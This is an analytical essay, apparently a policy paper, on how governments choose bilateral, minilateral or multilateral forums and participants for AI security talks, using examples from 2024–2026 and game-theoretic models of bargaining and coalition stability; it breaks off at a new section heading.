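# Choosing Bilateral or Multilateral Forums and Participants for International AI Security Talks

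## The decision and the forums available

AI security talks are talks between states on dangers from artificial intelligence to national or international security. Their subjects include military AI, misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about a decade, and the subjects and meetings have multiplied since 2023. The meetings range from a few officials from two countries to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe the Dialogue in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states alongside companies, academics and civic groups.

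A government that wants an agreement on one of these dangers has to choose a forum and then the participants. A forum is the setting of the talks: who may attend, how participants make decisions, what is on the agenda and what becomes public. A poor choice of either can hamper the talks from the start. When American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Officials from such a department can discuss the overall relationship between the two countries, but they are presumably less able to discuss how to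 test a model.

### Terms

Bilateral talks involve two governments. Minilateral talks bring together a small group of states chosen for a purpose, and multilateral talks involve many states, usually under standing rules. The distinction between a small group and many states is imprecise. Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by August 2026 but still counts as minilateral here because its members share a purpose and outsiders cannot join at will.

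A multilateral forum is universal if every state may join, even if important states stay away. The United States, for example, did not attend the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports the view that such a process remains universal as long as the absent state could attend if it wished. That is formally correct, but it offers little reassurance when the absent state is the leading AI power.

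Diplomats classify talks by the number of participants and by whether they are officials or private experts. Track 1 talks include only officials, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track 2 talks include only private experts, whose agreements do not bind governments. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says think tanks, scholars and retired military officers can keep discussing risk assessment and crisis decisions alongside the official channel.

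Forums also differ in how they reach decisions. Under a consensus rule, a text passes if no participant objects, so every participant has a veto. Under majority voting, a text passes when enough participants vote for it, even if others object. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, works by consensus. The UN General Assembly votes, and the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions and a simple majority for the rest. In the Assembly's committees, where states first take up a draft, a simple majority is always enough.

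Majority voting usually produces a weak result. General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations, so a state that loses the vote has no duty to act on them. Under consensus, powerful states have at least acquiesced to whatever is adopted, but very little may be adopted. Consensus also gives each state a veto, which is why, according to Just Security, many major military states want talks on autonomous weapons to stay in the CCW and out of the General Assembly.

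### Four features that can vary separately

Membership, decision rule, publicity and agenda are separate choices. Bilateral talks can be public, for example, and UN forums can make decisions without everyone agreeing.

A forum may admit participants who have no say in its decisions. In the CCW's expert group, only the 128 parties can block a text, but any state or non-governmental organisation may attend. The G7 is limited to seven large democracies and the EU, but for its June 2026 summit at Évian the French hosts brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners. They also invited executives from technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, to a working lunch with leaders. A state or company with no part in the decision can sometimes still make its case, which may be enough for its purposes.

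A forum's founding document often sets its decision rule, but the mandate for a single piece of work can also set one. In 2023, the CCW parties instructed their expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). Some forums effectively have no decision rule. A host government circulates a declaration, and each state chooses whether to sign. This avoids the veto, but the states whose restraint matters most may not sign.

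Governments can decide separately whether to disclose that talks exist, what they are about, what delegates said, and the text they agreed. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, an expert dialogue for which Tanner and colleagues wrote their briefing, follows the Chatham House rule and publishes what participants said without naming the speakers.

The parties can leave the issue they dispute most off the agenda. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the alert proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan in September 2026, during talks that excluded export controls on chips. Under a consensus rule, a party can also use the agenda to stop talks before they start. Earlier in 2026, the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all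 UN members. According to Just Security, the commission could then meet only informally, to discuss its own working methods.

The US-China dialogue on AI in the autumn of 2026 shows that a small forum need not be secret. It has only two members, and both sides announced it publicly. The White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced the same two steps in *Urgent* (2026), with a next round in November. Before the leaders' November summit in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides planned to share testing methods. Afterwards, Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed on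 human involvement in major military actions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The talks themselves remain private, as do some important details. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel.

The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, is open to all 193 UN members and can approve resolutions without consensus. In late November 2026 it approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian draft supports the UN's scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил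 российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Under a consensus rule, any one of the 57 opponents could have blocked it. A two-thirds rule would also have blocked it, since only 58% of the 136 votes cast for or against were in favor.

The four choices still affect one another. Just Security suggests that the sponsors of a new UN process on military AI could attract the United States and Russia by offering a consensus rule, because both would be more willing to take part if they knew they could veto an unwelcome result. The agenda can also influence membership. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry says the September AI talks took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Trade and finance officials are the natural delegates to such a mechanism, whereas diplomats and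 security officials led the 2024 meeting. A government that takes its problem to an existing forum gets all four features together. To change any of them, it needs a new mandate or a new forum, and the other members have a say in both.

### The main forums in December 2026

Membership figures for the newer groups go out of date quickly. The figures below for Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization are Tanner and colleagues' counts from August 2026. The entry on the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands began, follows Just Security's account from July.

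| Forum | Members | How it decides | Subject | Non-state participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | Risks and benefits of AI; channel for incidents | Official channel; no announced role for outsiders |
| CCW expert group | 128 treaty parties; other states may attend | Consensus | Lethal autonomous weapons | May attend, cannot block |
| UN General Assembly committees | All 193 UN members | Simple majority | Military AI in the First Committee; AI and development in the Second | No vote |
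| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members; next session New York, May 2027 | Discussion, no binding text | Civilian AI | Yes: companies, academics, civic groups |
| REAIM summits | Open to all states except Russia; next summit Nairobi, April 2027 | Each state endorses or declines | Military AI in general | Yes, including companies |
| AI summit series (Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) | Governments that the host invites | Each state signs or declines | AI safety at first, later a much wider agenda | Yes, with companies prominent |
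| G7 | Seven states and the EU, plus the host's guests | Consensus among leaders | In 2026: child safety, supply chains, incident sharing, infrastructure | At the host's invitation |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members in November 2024, including the EU | Agreement among the institutes | Methods for testing advanced models | Experts, at some meetings |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, with more than 12 affiliates taking part in its June summit | Each state signs a non-binding declaration | Supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths | Companies, as commercial partners |
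| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 states signed the founding agreement in July 2026 | Body still taking shape | AI development and cooperation, under Chinese leadership | Companies attend the Shanghai conference held alongside |
| Unofficial expert dialogues | Individuals, by invitation | No power to decide for states | Varies; AI in nuclear command is one subject | They consist of them |

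The United States and China meet in only some of these forums. The G7 and Pax Silica exclude China, and the United States does not belong to the organisation China is building. Both countries belong to the CCW and the UN, but American commitment to the UN meetings varies. A senior White House adviser spoke at the Global Dialogue in July, a few weeks after the United States skipped the exchanges on military AI. China attended those exchanges, supported a new UN process, and criticised the United States for weak oversight of its AI companies.

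Broad membership has not so far produced binding limits on military AI. The CCW group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN meeting transcript, after three years of work on elements of a legal instrument. The treaty's review conference agreed in November to more talks but made no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The 163 states counted in the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* would be enough to carry almost any vote, but they supported a General Assembly resolution, and a majority there has no force in the CCW, which works by consensus.

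### How AI differs from nuclear arms as a subject of talks

Much of what diplomats know about negotiating over dangerous technology comes from nuclear arms control, and it applies imperfectly to AI. Governments own nuclear weapons and can make promises about them, but private firms build the most capable AI systems, and the government at the table may have little control over those firms. The US executive order on frontier AI of June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues describe it, sets up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and it expressly disclaims any licensing regime. A US negotiator who promised a limit on new models would be promising something that the order provides no means to enforce. Unlike a warhead, the same AI model can also serve both civilian and military purposes, such as writing office software and searching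 an adversary's network for flaws. The UN has assigned civilian AI to the Global Dialogue and military AI to other bodies, but a danger like AI-assisted cyberattack fits neither category well. The technology also changes faster than diplomacy. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double five to nine times during a three-year mandate like that of the CCW group, growing roughly 35-fold to 500-fold.

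These are differences of degree. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and private companies run many power reactors. Arms control could cope with that partly because fissile material is scarce and inspectors can measure it. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which is also scarce and fairly easy to count. The UN panel puts the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. But the two governments left chip controls out of their September talks in Manhattan on the dangers of AI, even though chips are the part of AI that inspectors could most easily check.

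## Matching the forum to the kind of disagreement

Washington and Beijing probably left chip controls out of their September talks because they want opposite things; difficulty of inspection cannot explain the omission. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States designed its export controls to protect an American advantage in AI. China would gain if they were removed. Neither better inspectors nor a scientific report on what the chips can do would change those opposing interests. A government therefore has to work out what kind of disagreement it faces before it picks a forum.

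States disagree about AI dangers in at least five ways: over facts, such as the size of a risk; over the meaning of terms such as "human control"; over the division of gains and burdens; over whether the other side will comply; and over standing, which means who is entitled to decide. *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, explains the membership and rules of international bodies by four features of the problem that states face: distribution, enforcement, uncertainty and the number of actors. This list partly overlaps with the five disagreements but doesn't treat meaning or standing separately, and both come up in AI talks. Most disputes mix several kinds of disagreement. Delegates also sometimes give a false reason for refusing, so a government's response to an offer is usually better evidence of the real disagreement than its stated objection.

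### Facts

A dispute is over facts if each side can name a finding that would change its position. One government may think that a new model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, while another thinks the model adds nothing to what textbooks already provide. Their dispute is factual if a test of the model would change either government's position, but not if both would keep their positions whatever the result.

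Experts who do not negotiate for governments are the best people to settle such questions. In a negotiation, evidence of a large risk strengthens the case for restrictions, so a delegate who opposes them has a reason to contest the evidence. Official talks between rivals can also get sidetracked. According to China-US Focus, US-China talks on common AI risks tend to stall over technology restrictions and sanctions.

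The UN's scientific panel on AI is an attempt to separate evidence from policy. It has 40 members from all five UN regions, who serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The panel's preliminary report (2026) lists members from Iran and Israel, and from India and Pakistan, countries whose official delegations seldom agree on security. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies. According to IPS News, Bengio told reporters that recommendations would politicise and "pollute" the panel's work.

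There is some early evidence that this approach helps. Tanner and colleagues record that participants in an expert dialogue three weeks after the panel's report came out saw growing agreement across forums about AI risks, and partly credited that report and the separate International AI Safety Report. But these were the impressions of a few specialists, and governments may see things differently. The line between evidence and policy is also not always clear. The panel attributes the AI divide between countries to unequal capacity to influence the technology's development as well as unequal access to it. That may well be true, but it also supports poorer countries' demands for investment and a larger say.

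UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel "fully independent" at the launch, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A week later, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. Members serve in a personal capacity, so they do not answer to a government, but that does not settle who chose them or who could change the text. A government that dislikes a finding is likely to ask about both.

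The International AI Safety Report is clearer about who controls its text. According to the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. However, Bengio both leads the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so a government that distrusts one is unlikely to accept the other as an independent check.

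The UN panel is also slow for security talks. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). At the rate of improvement the panel estimates, AI agents' capacity on software tasks would double about two to three times between annual reports. The panel will publish shorter briefs in the meantime, but it plans to cover the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Two governments that disagree about a model released last month will have to test it themselves or find a tester they both accept.

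### Meanings

Governments disagree over meaning when they accept the same sentence but apply it differently. Asking each government about a concrete case can reveal the disagreement. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should be involved in major military actions. Each government could be asked whether an officer who approves 200 targets in ten minutes counts as involved. If their answers differ, they have agreed on less than it seemed. The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is easier to apply because it names a single decision.

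This problem extends well beyond military AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese policy texts, finds that governments share a vocabulary of safety, risk, transparency and accountability but translate it into different procedures and enforcement. The paper treats this divergence as more than a coordination failure because the three jurisdictions differ in what they think they are governing.

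A small group of bilingual experts can find such differences by going through cases one by one. An American-Chinese glossary of AI terms is one product of this kind of work, and China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* credits it with letting the two systems communicate accurately, though not with harmonising their policies. A summit is a poor setting for this because leaders need a text before it ends, and a vague word lets everyone sign. Vague wording that keeps talks going can be useful, but only if the governments then appoint someone to work out the details.

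### Gains and costs

A dispute is over division when both sides would prefer any of several agreements to none but rank those agreements differently. Compensation on another subject should then be able to persuade a side to accept an agreement it ranks lower. Brookings cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who thinks the talks should aim for safety agreements that somewhat restrict Chinese AI development and put mild limits on American systems too. Both governments might prefer such a deal to no limits and still argue for years about how mild the American limits should be.

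In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Fearon (1998) offered an explanation for why such arguments last. States must choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and the longer the agreement will last, the more each side gains by holding out for the version it prefers. Earlier theorists had held that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation. Fearon accepted that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce.

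His basic model has two states and two possible deals. State 1 receives x a year from one deal and y from the other, and State 2 receives 1 − x or 1 − y. Since x is larger than y, the states prefer different deals. Each waits for the other to give in, and meanwhile pays a yearly cost, c₁ or c₂, for having no agreement. Both discount future years at a rate r, so a low r means that they care a great deal about the future. The prize for outlasting the other side is (x − y)/r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero. If neither side gives in at once, the average wait is:

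(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's numerical example, getting the better deal is worth 20% more than getting the worse one (x = 1, y = 0, and each state's cost of disagreement is 5), and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The average wait is then one year, and the states settle within a year about 63% of the time. If the discount rate is 2%, the average wait is five years, and the chance of settling in the first year falls to 18%. Higher costs of disagreement shorten the wait, and doubling them at the 10% discount rate cuts the average to six months. These are the model's longest average waits for these values, and it also has equilibria in which one side is likely to concede immediately.

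After the states choose a deal, each can still gain in the short run by cheating. Suppose that State 1 receives z a year under the deal and a while it cheats, and that cheating goes undetected for a time Δ. Under the threat that any detected cheating ends cooperation for good, State 1 will comply if:

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c₁)/(a − z)]

State 2's condition is the same with c₂ in place of c₁ and 1 − z in place of z. Quick detection makes compliance more likely, and so does a low r, which also makes the bargaining longer. A lopsided deal is harder to sustain because the state that receives less has more reason to cheat. If the states expect that neither deal would hold, they have no reason to bargain seriously. In that case, Fearon expects vague agreements, discussions about monitoring, or no talks at all.

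The history of nuclear testing fits this account. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over a comprehensive test ban for six years, disagreeing mainly about the number and conduct of on-site inspections. In 1963 they settled on a limited ban that each could monitor without entering the other's territory. But Fearon assessed the evidence only preliminarily, and his result depends partly on assuming that only two deals are possible. When states can propose any compromise, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement and others still predict long delays. Tingley, who also studies how repeated interaction can lead to worse outcomes, acknowledges that most experiments find the opposite.

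If Fearon is roughly right, governments should be wary of starting with a permanent treaty or institution. An agreement that expires after two years gives each side less reason to hold out for better terms, and AI changes so quickly that few technical limits would stay useful for much longer. Two governments can adopt and renew such agreements between themselves without amending a treaty among 128 parties. The talks should be private, so that concessions do less political damage at home, and the agenda should be wide enough for trades. Because chips were excluded from the September talks, China could not use those talks to offer a concession on AI incidents in return for access to chips. A scientific panel is the wrong body for this sort of dispute because its members have nothing to trade.

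Multilateral talks have one advantage here, because the other members can threaten to proceed without a state that holds out. France and Germany used that threat against Britain in the negotiations over the Single European Act. The threat has little force against a state the agreement needs, and limits on the most advanced AI models need at least the United States and China.

### Trust

A government with a trust problem would accept the terms if it could be sure the other side would comply. An offer of inspection shows whether trust is the real obstacle. According to Fearon, the American military often cited monitoring problems when objecting to the SALT I missile agreement, though its real complaint was about the terms. If a government still objects after a good offer of inspection, the negotiators should go back to how the agreement divides gains and burdens.

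But inspection can also create distrust. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that a mouse in a room with cheese will go for the cheese, meaning that American inspectors would spy. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a similar problem today. China may see proposed AI limits as a covert way to contain its rise, and it hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control depends on.

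Small technical talks about how to verify compliance are a sensible place to start. Bucknall and colleagues examine four ways joint safety research could backfire: it could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than it helps one's own side, expose secrets, or let a partner cause deliberate harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation. American and Soviet teams set a precedent during the Cold War with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which they worked on methods for checking nuclear limits. A universal forum is a bad setting for this work because neither rival will demonstrate anything sensitive in front of nearly 200 other delegations.

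### Standing

Sometimes a government objects to who is deciding and would accept much the same text from another source. According to China Focus, the United States rejects "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China supports multilateral oversight. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, reviewed policy statements from both countries for Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-security laboratory. They also found that the two countries disagree over the UN's role and the values AI rules should reflect.

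States that resent exclusion are more likely to accept a decision if they take part in the talks. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in the July expert dialogue saw the UN Global Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. A small group that announces rules for everyone will provoke these states even if the rules are good. But an open UN forum can provoke the United States, so there may be no neutral forum. Washington and Beijing could get around this by making an agreement that binds only themselves and taking any part that affects other states to a universal forum. Neither government would then have to concede the general question of who should govern AI.

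### Looking for common ground in documents

Governments can look for likely disagreements before they meet by comparing what each side has published. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) compares government and company documents from the United States and China. In a later version of the study, co-authors McGlynn and Ding (2025) report that the team read 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in the original languages. The researchers adapted the coding scheme of AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, to record which risks each document raised and which remedies it proposed. They then graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. Algorithmic transparency and system reliability were among the subjects with strong or moderate overlap.

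Siddiqui and colleagues also suggested who should discuss what:

- **Governments (Track 1):** tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to keep AI models from non-state actors.
- **Governments and companies together:** technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.
- **Industry groups:** content provenance, meaning ways to trace where a piece of content came from.
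- **Private experts (Track 2):** newer approaches to safety and governance, especially those on which American and Chinese views may already overlap.

Later events gave the first suggestion some support. In May 2026 Bessent announced that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. By November the two governments also planned to share testing methods.

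The other study, by Lin Zhu, Wilson Wong, Alfred M. Wu and Minqiang Zhu, found weaker agreement between the national governments. The team examined 200 official documents from 2016 to July 2024, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* (2026). It combined close reading with a computer analysis of recurring terms and the links between them. Washington relied on markets and voluntary guidance, while Beijing relied on a central plan. Local policies were more alike, with California resembling Guangdong and Montana resembling Qinghai, because regions with similar wealth and technology faced similar problems. The study did not assign topics to diplomatic tracks, though the school's summary suggests exchanges between cities and universities. These exchanges could help with retraining workers or improving public services, but cities have no authority over military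 AI or export controls.

Agreement between documents is weak evidence of what governments will accept in a negotiation. Siddiqui and colleagues set aside topics that were too sensitive, so their method could not reveal the hardest disputes. They collected their documents in April 2024 and relied partly on a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. More importantly, governments use these documents to state what they want for themselves. American and Chinese officials may both want reliable AI systems without wanting to make each other's systems more reliable. For example, the study lists tests for dangerous capabilities as a topic for official talks, yet Bucknall and colleagues, who include Siddiqui, warn that tests involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could leak sensitive security information.

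### How participants change the dispute

The choice of participants can change what the dispute is about. Tanner and colleagues report that six months of consultations before the UN Global Dialogue drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use AI. Most other groups put safety first.

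Capacity-building leads to disputes over distribution (who pays and who benefits), while safety more often raises questions about the size of a risk or whether anyone can check compliance. A meeting of all governments will therefore tend to spend its time on distribution, and adding scientists and civic groups should pull it toward safety. The consultation is only rough evidence for this, since the respondents chose to take part and an overall ranking for "governments" hides differences among them. The American speaker at the Dialogue, for instance, emphasised adoption and economic growth. A state that wants safety commitments from a universal forum should still expect to offer help with capacity in return. Demands for such help would probably carry less weight in talks among a few advanced AI powers.

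| Kind of disagreement | Sign that it is present | Suitable forum | Sign that the forum was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Each side can name a finding that would change its position | Independent experts who do not recommend policy; joint testing for new models | Delegates accept or reject evidence according to the policy it supports |
| Meanings | Both sides accept a sentence but apply it differently to a concrete case | A small bilingual expert group that works through cases | Everyone signs, and each government then declares its existing practice compliant |
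| Gains and costs | Both sides prefer several deals to none but rank them differently | Private talks among states with something to trade, aimed at short, renewable agreements | Experts agree about the risk, but delegations keep repeating their opening demands |
| Trust | Objections fade when the other side offers credible inspection | Small technical talks on verification | The talks produce promises that nobody can check |
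| Standing | A government objects to who is deciding but would accept similar terms from another source | A forum in which the objecting state has a seat, or separate agreements in two forums | Outsiders reject the text without discussing its content |

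## How many states an agreement needs

Governments can test whether an agreement needs a particular state by asking whether the agreement would still reduce the risk without it. If it would not, that state is essential, however many others sign. If the risk would fall almost as much, the state is optional, and organisers can decide whether to invite it on other grounds, such as fairness or cost.

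Organisers should also try removing states in groups, since several states may matter together even if none matters alone. They also need to specify how long the agreement must last, because a state that is irrelevant to a one-year agreement may be able to undermine a ten-year one.

### Applying the test to three goals

A warning line for AI incidents needs only two states. It is meant to stop one government from mistaking an accident or a criminal attack for a deliberate act by the other. The line that the United States and China announced in September 2026 needs both countries but would lose little if France stayed out. Other pairs of rivals can set up their own lines without waiting for other states to join.

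Limits on training the most capable models are harder. By the UN panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, so an agreement between the two would cover about 90%. Greenhouse gas emissions are spread across many more countries. *A minilateral solution for global climate change* (Falkner, 2015) reviews proposals for small climate clubs of two to twenty members. The writer Moisés Naím, who wanted the smallest group with the largest possible effect, settled on about twenty countries, which together produced 75% to 80% of emissions.

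Without the United States, a training limit would leave three-quarters of that computing power unrestricted. China has only 15%, but its participation also matters because Chinese developers are close behind American ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at around seven months. On either estimate, an American limit without China would be effective for less than a year. A government that joins later also cannot recall copies of downloadable models that its companies have already released.

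A limit that covered only the United States and China would last longer, but Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So a one-year agreement may need only those two countries, while a ten-year agreement would need every state that could build a leading model in that time.

The list of states an agreement needs also grows as the limit gets stricter. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the number of calculations used in training). By their figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² FLOP in around a week. A cluster a hundred times larger, with roughly $50 million worth of chips, could therefore reach the prohibited level in the same time, and most governments could afford that. Better algorithms make the problem worse, since the computation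 needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year, which would come to 243-fold over five years. Delay could also lengthen the list. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if catastrophically dangerous systems already existed, governments would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, even on small clusters, and more states have small clusters than large ones.

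Control over chips can further reduce the number of states an agreement needs. A state that cannot get chips cannot break the agreement's limit, so if a few chip-producing states cooperate, many others don't have to sign. But all the important suppliers have to cooperate. As the political scientist Kenneth Oye pointed out about strategic embargoes, a single supplier that doesn't comply can give the target the technology it needs. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is therefore essential to any agreement that relies on withholding them, even though its companies don't train the leading models.

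Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a party, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Pax Silica also worked around the problem by having Taiwan endorse the group's principles in a separate joint statement, according to Tanner and colleagues.

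The number of states needed to ban a class of autonomous weapon depends on how hard the weapon is to build. A handful of producers may be enough if it requires rare components, but dozens of states matter if any competent army can build it from commercial drones and free software. A partial ban could still spare some civilians, since each state that gives up the weapon removes one possible user. But a government is unlikely to give it up while a hostile neighbour keeps it, so the essential parties will tend to be groups of rivals. Exporters matter as well. The CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for banning a weapon before it spreads, also forbids its parties to transfer such lasers to anyone.

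### Why each extra state adds difficulty

The number of relationships that can go wrong grows much faster than the number of states in a negotiation. A group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair may have a dispute to settle or a side deal to make. Two states form one pair, the 24 signatories of Pax Silica form 276, and the 193 members of the UN form 18,528. These counts overstate the work of negotiating, because states form blocs and negotiate over a common text.

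Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, described three ways that involving more states makes cooperation harder. One is that it becomes harder to work out what everyone wants. Avoiding nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 required cooperation between two governments, whereas in 1914 it was far harder even to identify which states mattered and what terms would satisfy them all.

A larger group is also more likely to include a state that cannot or will not comply. Its government may care little about the future, or be too weak to control its companies and armed forces. If each state had a 2% chance of being such a state, the chance that a group includes at least one would be 4% for two members, 33% for twenty and 98% for 193.

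Cheating is also harder to punish without hurting other members when an agreement has many of them. Between two states, retaliation hurts only the cheater. If one of twenty states secretly trains a prohibited model and the others respond by resuming their own training, they also punish the members that complied, and they bring back the danger the agreement was supposed to reduce. Oye concluded that in large groups, threatening to answer cheating with cheating can spread the cheating.

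He suggested two remedies. First, states can create common rules and shared enforcement, so that they can punish one violator without abandoning the agreement. During the Cold War, for example, Western governments kept an agreed list of goods that none of them should sell to the Soviet bloc, which made it clearer what counted as a violation. Second, states can divide the problem among smaller groups, but this usually reduces the total gain and often harms outsiders, who may then try to undermine the arrangement.

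*Coordination in large numbers*, a study that simulated states trying to settle on one of three possible outcomes, found that large groups managed this more easily than small ones because denser networks spread information about preferences more efficiently. This is plausible for a shared definition or a format for incident reports, where no state gains much by deviating. The finding is less applicable to training limits, where the temptation to cheat is the main difficulty.

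The more important reply is that large negotiations usually involve fewer states than they appear to. Kahler (1992) argued in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* that the postwar institutions were open to many states but relied heavily on cooperation among a few great powers. The requirements for joining were low enough for poorer and weaker states to meet. Falkner gives the example of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. After two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, agreed on a short political text, which was later incorporated into the UN climate process.

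If Kahler is right, organisers have to decide separately how many states will work out the bargain and how many will join it. The number of states present at the end is a poor guide to how many negotiated seriously. Copenhagen also shows the limits of having a small group work out the bargain, since the group there produced a political statement instead of the treaty that governments had been trying to negotiate.

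### Agreements that enforce themselves

No world government can force a state to join an agreement or stay in it. The economist Scott Barrett therefore asked in 1994 which agreements would survive if every state acted in its own interest. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research that followed. An agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Economists first used these two conditions to study price-fixing cartels.

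Suppose that a state loses 10 by restraining itself, and that its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. No state will restrain itself alone, since it would lose a net 7. If k states restrain themselves together, each of them gets 3k − 10 and every other state gets 3k.

| Members | Each member's gain if all members restrain | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1, so they would not bother | 9 |
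| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |

In an agreement with four members, each gains 2. If one leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so they stop and the leaver gets nothing. No member has a reason to leave. With five members, each gains 5, but a member that leaves gets 12 because the other four continue, so it leaves. The stable size is therefore four, whether the world has ten states or 193.

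The stable agreement achieves only about 2% of the total possible gain. If all 193 UN members restrained themselves, each would gain 569. Under the stable agreement, the four states that join gain 2 each and the 189 that stay out gain 12 each. Because outsiders do better, every state would prefer that someone else joined. More elaborate versions of the model give similar results. Barrett's early work and that of Carraro and Siniscalco typically produced agreements of two or three states, and a later paper found a maximum of four under a common set of assumptions about costs and benefits.

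Treaties with far more than four members do exist. Some may require little beyond what their members would have done anyway, and others change the incentives with payments, trade benefits or penalties. The model is best read as a warning about agreements that require more than that but leave the incentives unchanged.

### When states are unequal

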